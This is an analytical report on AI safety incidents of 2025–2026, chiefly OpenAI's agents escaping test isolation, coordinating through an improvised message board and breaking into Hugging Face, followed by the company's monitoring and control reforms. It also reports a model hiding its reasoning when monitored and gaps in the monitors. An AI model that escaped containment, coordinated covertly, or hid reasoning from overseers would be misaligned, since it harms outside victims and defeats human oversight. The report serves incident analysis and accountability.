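The picture-editing button exposed a worse weakness, because nobody had to get around a review to launch it. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. These warnings were much more specific than the unease of OpenAI's testers. The Post relied on internal documents and former employees, some of them anonymous. According to heise online's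 *Media report*, the Post also found that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had several dozen. Two employees said that Musk had been pushing since May to make Grok more popular.

Two regulators are investigating X's release decisions. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, among other duties. The European Union requires platforms to produce a similar report before they deploy a feature with a critical impact on their risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced an investigation that covers whether X produced this report for Grok.

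None of X's three annual risk reports under EU law mentioned Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle reports that people later used Grok to make at least 23,000 such images that were spread on X, and argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely related to it. X may dispute that, and neither case has produced a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, says that the regulator has narrowed its case to illegal content and is still gathering evidence.

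### Rare event or routine correction?

Software companies often withdraw faulty updates, so one released and withdrawn within a week may not seem like a rare event. OpenAI had released several updates to GPT-4o before April 2025 and knew how to restore an old version. Willison's comparison with an outage report fits this view, since engineers routinely write such reports.

Withdrawing the April update was routine, but OpenAI apparently had much less experience with a launch where the metrics were good and the model's personality was the problem. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. The failure seems to have been new enough to reveal how OpenAI weighed its evidence.

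Google's case is closer to a rare event, because Google kept the feature off for months and changed how it launched others. Grok's failures were not rare by January 2026, since xAI had dealt with three public failures in the previous eleven months and had described the gap in its own statements. Weick and Sutcliffe's point about mild audits turning brutal applies to xAI. An unapproved line in the prompt did little harm in February 2025, and it could have led xAI to check every way a change to Grok could reach the public.

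### Learning by releasing

Developers have a serious argument for releasing early and fixing what goes wrong. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi as saying in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab." After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly wrote that its tests would not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems and learn what matters to people.

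The coal mines offer some support for the argument, since they may have learned a good deal in total from their many minor accidents. An AI developer that releases often could learn in the same way, and can also find out things about its users that no laboratory test would show. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April was how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But it could have learned that from the version people already had, without giving them a worse one.

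Critics, including the NYU Stern center, usually reply that testing "in the wild" turns customers into test subjects. How much this matters depends on whether the harm is visible and whether the company can undo it. People noticed Gemini's false pictures immediately, and most of the damage was to Google's reputation. Flattery is harder to notice because the user may enjoy it, and restoring the old model does not reverse decisions people have already made on the flattering model's advice.

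With Grok, most of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to use the feature. Salvaggio (2026) cites an analysis that estimated the output at about 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, each extra day before the feature is withdrawn adds about 160,000 images. Withdrawing it does not remove the copies that people have saved or shared, so a quick rollback limits this kind of harm but does not repair it.

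Some families allege that a rushed release led to a relative's death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company moved up GPT-4o's 2024 launch to beat Google and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released the model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

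The one-week figure had been public since the Post's report, so a complaint that includes it doesn't independently confirm it. The plaintiffs also have to connect the release decision with what happened to each person, which is much harder than showing that testing was hurried. But the lawsuits raise a problem for the argument about rollback. Raine died before OpenAI released the April 2025 update, and the company withdrew that update by going back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. If the plaintiffs are right that the model was unsafe from the start, OpenAI had no safe version of it to return to.

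Developers can learn from real use while exposing fewer people to a flawed update. OpenAI proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates before everyone else. Volunteers at least know they are testing something, although people who sign up for early trials may be less vulnerable than the users who most need protection. Small trials also work only if developers measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small trial, and its good results helped persuade the company to release the update.

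### Testing time and approval since then

Competitive pressure has not eased. Fortune reports that Google's Gemini 3 beat its rivals' models in late 2025, which led OpenAI to declare a code red of its own. By August 2026, Google was struggling with stalled models and missed deadlines.

Developers have announced more changes to how they approve models than to how long they test them. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. In its annual responsibility report, published in February, Google (2026) wrote that its approach was now "fully embedded" in product development and research. This is the company's own description, and it is too general for outsiders to check. They could learn more from a record of how long each model was tested and any launches that testers delayed.

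xAI tested at least one model on a smaller group first. Before it released Grok 4.5 more widely in July 2026, staff at SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and at Musk's car company, Tesla, tried it privately, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. Musk said he was expanding access after positive feedback. The trial may have been useful for a model intended mainly for coding and office work. It would have been a poor test of the earlier failures, because engineers looking for help with code are unlikely to try undressing strangers in photographs, and positive feedback was also what misled OpenAI in April 2025.

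The EU has tried to make responsibility for such decisions more explicit. Its voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires signatories to say who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done. Signatories must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the division of responsibilities because this most needs clarifying. A developer could still name someone as the owner of a risk without letting that person delay a launch.

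## How warnings travelled inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a computer. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, but some got online. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

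On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to these documents, staff had three warnings before the intrusion, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Almost everything the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose.

### Three warnings

In May, OpenAI was training several new research models. On May 12, an agent that was missing a file left a note requesting it in an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, some agents were also reaching the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of this internet access and an agent using the message board.

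OpenAI has not identified this team or said how the team interpreted the discovery. The team may have seen it as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns credit for a task in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI describes fighting reward hacking as a constant effort and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed, so one more case might not have seemed worth reporting. It is also unclear whom the team told, or whether it had the authority to stop the training. If the team tried to close the agents' route to the internet, it failed, because agents were still reaching outside sites through the same service on June 4.

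On June 27, a security tool detected something probing OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software, and found that the agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped. An alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. The responders apparently missed a more serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before. Staff found evidence of this only on July 5.

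The word "advised" suggests that someone else made the final decision, but OpenAI hasn't said who. Whoever it was could have paused the test two weeks before the intrusion.

Late on July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked the service out. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorized administrator account on it, and treated the matter as a security incident. They took the service offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. This time the work had already stopped, so the important decision was whether to restart it, and OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

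OpenAI says that on July 5 the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Nobody may have told them, or someone may have told them without their understanding what it meant. Responders had found the board only eight days earlier. If those responders reported to the same leaders, the finding didn't have to pass between departments to reach them.

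Before Three Mile Island, nobody at Babcock & Wilcox seems to have compared Kelley's memo with Michelson's analysis. OpenAI's staff apparently also failed to compare what they learned in May with what they learned in June. Turner's incubation period was much shorter here, about six and a half weeks from the discovery in May to the intrusion.

### Finding out from the victim

By the end of July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. When the agents broke into Hugging Face three days later, the company's security staff noticed, but nobody at OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

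OpenAI's next useful alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the software service. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the following day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) took the delay as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI might have taken even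 longer to make the connection if Hugging Face had kept poorer records.

### Were the warnings clear at the time?

OpenAI wrote in its post that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response." The technical report has the same sentence with "could" instead of "should". OpenAI therefore conceded in the post that staff fell short, but in the report only that a different outcome was possible.

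The advice of June 27 may have been reasonable. If staff had cleared dozens of similar alerts that month, they had some reason to clear another. But OpenAI hasn't published how often hacking tests set off alerts or how many of those alerts were harmless, and the advice can't be judged fairly without those figures.

But the case for "should" is stronger, because the responders had found a message board shared by the agents, as well as hacking. Agents in ExploitGym were supposed to attack software, but in isolation from one another. The message board meant that the isolation had failed, and staff could see that without knowing what would happen in July. Hindsight bias may make the advice look worse than it was, but it can't explain the finding, which the responders made two weeks before the intrusion.

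OpenAI also described the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. The individual parts were common, although this description makes the incident sound like one of Perrow's normal accidents. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Agents had been leaving one another messages since the middle of May.

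The industry had also seen this kind of behavior before. In May, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had published a review of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. OpenAI had contributed information to that review, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of cooperating agents the first known case of its kind. The event was rare because of its scale and its victim, much as the Cerro Grande fire was unusual because of where it spread.

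### A repair and a reorganization

On July 5 and 6, staff made a careful but local repair. They removed a credential that many agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office complains that the company let its tests continue after each warning. This is slightly unfair to the July 5 responders, who did take the service offline, but the tests were running again two days later.

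The repair didn't change who had to be told about strange behavior by agents or who could approve a restart. It also addressed only the software service, though part of the problem lay in the models. The research model had been in training while agents had the old board and internet access. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some related behavior, and replacing the service didn't change what the model had already learned.

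OpenAI's response after July 19 was much broader. It disabled ExploitGym and, by July 23, had shut down the whole family of research models except for one version, which it found and shut down six days later. On July 25, it stopped all training of the model responsible. Teams from across the company reported regularly to executives. In August, OpenAI announced plans that would amount to a reorganization if carried out, changing who must be told about misbehaving agents and who may stop or restart their work.

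OpenAI therefore responded in two very different ways within a month. NASA had likewise done little about the foam that damaged a booster on *Atlantis*, then made sweeping inquiries after the loss of *Columbia*. Public embarrassment probably wasn't the only reason OpenAI changed, because responders began stopping the tests on July 19, before they knew about the connection to Hugging Face. By then the agents had also gone further than before, taking control of a research cluster instead of a single service. This greater damage probably explains the decision to stop the tests, and the public crisis may explain why OpenAI went on to rethink its rules. But the damage and the crisis came within about two days of each other, so it's impossible to separate their effects using this case alone.

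### What OpenAI planned to change

OpenAI says novel behavior by agents doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The crew at Cerro Grande had a similar problem when their fire was no longer going to plan but was not officially an escaped fire. OpenAI is less direct about ownership and decision rights, but its promises to clarify both imply they were unclear. The table matches these weaknesses to the remedies announced on August 26.

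| Weakness | Remedy | Status on August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Some behavior by agents fit no incident category | A scale of severity that defines which behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents | In development |
| Nobody clearly owned such incidents | A more specific list of teams that must take part in the response | Planned |
| Decision rights were unclear | Rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |
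| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests | Monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning | Required, with wider coverage still under way |

The missing monitoring is the hardest weakness to excuse. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would have blocked hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Reading the agents' reasoning would not have spoiled that measurement. The company already monitored most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs this way, but not these tests, where the agents were told to hack and had fewer restrictions.

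The most concrete change is a 30-minute limit on investigating the most severe alerts, which now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within that time that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it.

The rule might have helped on July 19. If the alert at 12:03 had counted as severe and paged staff at once, they would have had to clear it or pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

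It is less clear that the rule would have helped on June 27. The alert that day correctly detected agents probing the network, but staff thought it didn't justify stopping. If "false positive" includes real activity with an apparently innocent explanation, such as a hacking test, they could have cleared the alert within the half hour and carried on. The unfinished severity scale therefore matters as much as the deadline. If the finished scale required a pause whenever agents coordinated without authorization, the explanation that satisfied the on-call staff would no longer be enough.

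OpenAI is also working on tools that would stop every test of a given kind at once, and on automatic shutdown when nobody answers the page.

### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks its agents' actions and their *chain of thought*, the written text in which they reason, for signs of trouble. OpenAI says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

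This is plausible because there was plenty to detect. The new message board appeared about two and a half days before agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted in their reasoning that it was unauthorized.

OpenAI ran this test after it knew what had happened. While investigating, it improved its monitor's ability to recognize the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation." OpenAI hasn't said exactly how much of this work went into the system it now uses. But a monitor adjusted to recognize these behaviors should do well on the incident they came from, so its success there is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. A fairer test would use an incident that the people adjusting the monitor had never seen.

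Such a test would also have to count false alarms in ordinary weeks, because OpenAI's claim covers only the monitor's benefit in the week of the disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI runs 20,000 agents in an uneventful week and that each page takes staff half an hour to check. If the monitor wrongly pages them for one agent in 1,000, they get 20 pages and spend 10 hours checking them. If it wrongly pages them for one in 100, they get 200 pages and spend 100 hours. At that rate, staff would probably start dismissing alerts quickly and might dismiss a real one.

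OpenAI's staff knew about the board two weeks before the intrusion, and one team had seen signs of it more than six weeks before. An extra alert on July 9 or 10, even from a perfect monitor, would have helped only if the person who received it had reacted differently from the on-call staff on June 27. The rules on escalation and pausing therefore matter more than the monitor's speed.

The claim may also not hold for newer models. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), OpenAI disclosed at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. A system that would have caught July's agents by reading their reasoning might therefore miss agents that write down less of the reasoning it needs to detect a problem.

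### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Wijk and colleagues received no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it to analyze roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol read most of this material, although agents running on the same model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. They warn that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

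The terms of the inquiry determined what it could find.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Dates | OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mostly about how the agents behaved and reasoned |
| Access | Transcripts, messages from the board and conversations with nine researchers, but no use of the main model involved |
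| Outside the inquiry | The events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the general scope and terms |

The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI developers, and that the three of them worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that these pressures affected judgment calls in drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions.

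These limits matter little for establishing what the agents did. In their 91-page report, the investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. It was commonly believed that the main aim was to steal the test's answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them.

But the investigators can't settle how OpenAI handled its warnings, because they didn't see its technical report before publication and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of their inquiry. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to build unauthorized message boards since at least May, but the investigators don't say when the researchers learned this. If they learned it in May, more people knew about the boards than OpenAI's account suggests, but the detail adds little if they learned it during the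 July investigation.

In July, METR had described a more thorough inquiry, which it thought could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behavior, interview staff and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. At OpenAI, METR's investigators got the transcripts and some of the interviews, but could not run the main model or assess the remedies.

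Neither of OpenAI's two outside reviews gives the public an independent account of how its staff make decisions in an emergency. WilmerHale examined how people at the company behaved during the 2023 board crisis, but OpenAI published only a short summary. After the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders published a long, detailed report on how the agents, not the staff, had behaved.

### Calls for accident investigators

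Several critics want investigators who don't need a company's permission. MeriTalk reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration on July 30, asking it to investigate with the help of independent auditors. In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel people to hand over evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

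A commentary in Fortune (2026) went further, arguing that the public knows about such incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite true of the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim noticed and announced first. It better describes the warnings in May and June, because they harmed nobody outside OpenAI and outsiders had no reason to look for them.

Some officials already have legal powers to question OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests and gave it until October 1 to answer 16 questions, the Deccan Chronicle reports. But Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and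 the technical expertise to investigate the incident and OpenAI's conduct.

Their proposal would fill the largest gap in the evidence. An investigator with these powers could ask the on-call staff what they knew on June 27, ask their leaders what they had read by July 5, and compare the answers with the messages from those days. The investigator could also request alerts from a quiet month to see whether staff had ignored one unusual warning or routinely ignored warnings. OpenAI might still not act on the findings, just as many of the Transportation Safety Board's railroad recommendations remain open.

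## Which changes held after the AI incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training in August and paused again in September, when another model got online. In November it published stricter rules for training and testing. By then Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

### The August pause

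Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the account was published on August 18.

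The conditions for restarting matter more than the pause, which was no more a reorganization than the suspension of prescribed burning after Cerro Grande. OpenAI now required stronger barriers around any work that runs model-written code. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which would include the one the agents had turned into a message board. It also extended its monitoring and adopted the 30-minute limit on investigating the most severe alerts.

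The intrusion wasn't the only reason for these changes. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The framework predates the intrusion and requires stronger safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI would probably have added some of the August controls anyway, though perhaps later and in a weaker form.

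OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra. At a recent staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Postponing a large training run can free chips for customers, so slowing down may have been easier for OpenAI than in a year with chips to spare, though this doesn't show that the shortage was a motive.

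### Another model gets online

In September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access. A month earlier, the company had described new controls designed so that a single compromise would not give access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the company had disclosed other cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

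On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

The September incident was the closest so far to a repeat of July's, and the August changes had mixed results. The isolation failed again, at least in part, but the response was much stronger. In July, staff found an unauthorized administrator account and restarted the hacking tests two days later. In September, OpenAI stopped a much wider range of work for eleven days over access that it described as limited.

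But OpenAI was still under close scrutiny. Senator Hawley had given the company until October 1 to answer his questions, and AI executives were due at the White House on September 29. This attention gave OpenAI good reasons to pause whether or not its habits had changed. Its handling of a similar alert in a year without outside scrutiny would be more informative.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that also gives some evidence of how quickly staff act. An agent reached an outside chatbot, and the monitoring system flagged the behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Detection was far better than in July, when Hugging Face noticed the intruders and OpenAI did not. But if the 30-minute limit applied to this run, staff exceeded it by about two hours.

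### The November rules

On November 18, OpenAI set out its safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research to use by staff to public release. The most important change was that it now trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. In August, the company had said it was isolating "higher-risk and untrusted" work. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the training run stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

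The new rule is easier to follow and check than the old one because nobody has to decide which work is risky enough to isolate. On June 27, OpenAI's staff made that kind of decision about a hacking test and got it wrong.

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. This tests the barriers directly, unlike a review of the paperwork, and can run every day. But the testers are the same kind of system as the models being contained, and if a tester found a hole and failed to report it, the barrier would look sound.

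OpenAI's *Control Room* also describes a new central system that connects to every research job in which a model is running and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A complete list of jobs would have been useful in July, when OpenAI took six days to find the last version of a model family that it thought it had shut down. But the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to intervene. On July 19, responders took about five and a half hours to stop the first runs after the alert, and a faster switch would not have helped while they were still working out what was happening.

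Model output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. This makes it less likely that the emergency backup will fail unnoticed, because a breakdown would interrupt ordinary work and people would complain at once. A partial fault would be harder to spot. If the system lost track of one job, that job would run as usual, and nobody would notice the fault until they tried to stop the job.

OpenAI now requires reviews before staff use a model and before its release. These reviews would have done little to stop the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model behind most of the attack was still in research. A check would have had to come during training or testing.

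A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, said structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing the framework. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases.

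A safety case restrains a company only if someone can reject it. Otherwise it may become what Birkland calls a fantasy document. A record of training runs that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because their safety cases were too weak would be better evidence of restraint than the safety cases themselves.

### What METR's October review describes

Two outside researchers, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, tested one of these safeguards from July 21 to August 11: the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. They had access to internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the review found gaps in the monitoring, which did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the work began.

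The October report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system as it stood on and before July 21 and does not evaluate changes then under way. OpenAI announced its wider monitoring four weeks after that date, so the report does not prove that the company broke its August promise to monitor such runs.

The review fits less well with OpenAI's August account of its earlier monitoring, which the company said had focused especially on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. Both accounts could be right if a separate system monitored the training runs, but anyone relying on OpenAI's account alone would have thought the monitoring was better than the review suggests.

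On October 29, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The August requirement also covered less capable models, down to the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, but applied only where models used tools. The October statement therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI has met the August requirement for models between those two levels.

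OpenAI also says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it actually uses. METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

The crisis probably didn't prompt this review, which began on the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Three weeks of access to a company's internal code would take more than a day to arrange. METR (2026) had also described a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. The intrusion may have made people take the results more seriously, but companies had already begun letting outsiders test their internal monitoring.

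In September, OpenAI promised outside evaluators wider access, including letting safety monitors from other organizations work inside the company. The July review can't show whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because the reviewers got their access before September. A second review of the current system would be a good test, especially if the reviewers could check the repairs.

### Three dismissals

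In early October, a dispute arose over how staff may talk to outside evaluators, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) focuses on that connection.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

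Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The Associated Press reports that he believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

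NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied abandoning the commitment.

Either side could be right about the reason. Some of what an evaluator sees could help a competitor or a hacker, so a company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what staff may share. A company could also enforce such rules selectively against people it finds inconvenient. Telling which happened would require seeing the messages and the policy, and knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material with outsiders such as suppliers or customers.

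The researchers' fear that colleagues will now keep quiet depends only partly on who is right. An engineer who sees that someone lost his job after dealing with METR may tell METR less, even if OpenAI had good grounds. More silence would do serious harm, because OpenAI's main failure before the intrusion was that warnings didn't reach the right people, or those people didn't act on them.

A fall in reporting caused by fear would also be hard to detect. If employees raise fewer concerns in 2027 than in 2026, OpenAI could cite this as a sign that its systems are safer. One way to tell the difference would be to compare employees' concerns with alerts from automatic monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring confirms 50 cases of misbehavior in each of two quarters, while staff reports fall from 40 to 15. The agents would be behaving about as badly as before, so fear would be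 a more likely explanation than safer systems, though staff might also have stopped reporting what they expect monitoring to catch.

The dismissals meant that, within three months of the intrusion, some of the people closest to the inquiry no longer worked at OpenAI. Each of them took away knowledge of what had gone wrong, and staff turnover is one of the ways organizations forget. But the dismissals don't show that OpenAI failed to learn from the intrusion.

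### OpenAI's record so far

The table sets OpenAI's commitments from August and September beside what followed.

| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Isolate higher-risk work from the internet | A research model got limited access in September. OpenAI then removed live internet access from frontier training |
| Build tools to stop every test of a given kind at once | OpenAI introduced Control Room on November 9 |
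| Monitor training and tests that use tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more | In October, OpenAI said it monitored all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations from the level of GPT-6 Astra upward |
| Develop safety documentation for frontier training | OpenAI published guidelines in September and said in November that it had introduced safety cases |
| Give outside evaluators wider access | After the dismissals, OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment |

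OpenAI has more written rules than it had in June, and several are specific enough to check. Someone with access could find out in an afternoon whether a training cluster has a live internet connection, but judging whether a safety case was good enough would take much longer and involve more argument.

The best evidence on spending is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This is a substantial commitment, but it grows with every new agent and competes with paying customers for the same chips. NASA's safety staff lost a similar competition for resources years after *Challenger*. OpenAI could publish the figure every year, though a drop could mean either more efficient monitoring or less of it.

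OpenAI has also followed its rules even when they caused delays. It said the new security requirements had slowed its research, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. It kept competing, however, and had released GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than a month after announcing the August pause.

The weeks since October without an escape are weak evidence that the changes work. OpenAI's models got online without permission in late May, early July and September, or about once every two months. If such escapes happen at random at that rate and the new rules made no difference, the chance of none between October 1 and December 5 would still be e^(−65/61), or about 34 percent. That chance would fall to 5 percent only after six months without an escape, at about the end of March 2027.

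This calculation is crude because it assumes a steady rate based on three escapes. Models are becoming more capable, and OpenAI now looks harder for escapes than it did in May. Other escapes may also have occurred without being publicly reported.

After only a few months, it is too early to know whether any of these changes will last. The safety gains in the coal mines Madsen studied took about five years to disappear, and seventeen years passed between the two shuttle disasters. OpenAI has kept its changes so far, but most of the people who lived through July are still there and legislators are still asking about it.

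### What other developers found

OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion on July 21. Anthropic disclosed the first of its own incidents on July 30 and had reported four by September 9. Meta followed in early August, and Google confirmed a similar event in September. This quick succession suggests that OpenAI's crisis led other companies to search their records.

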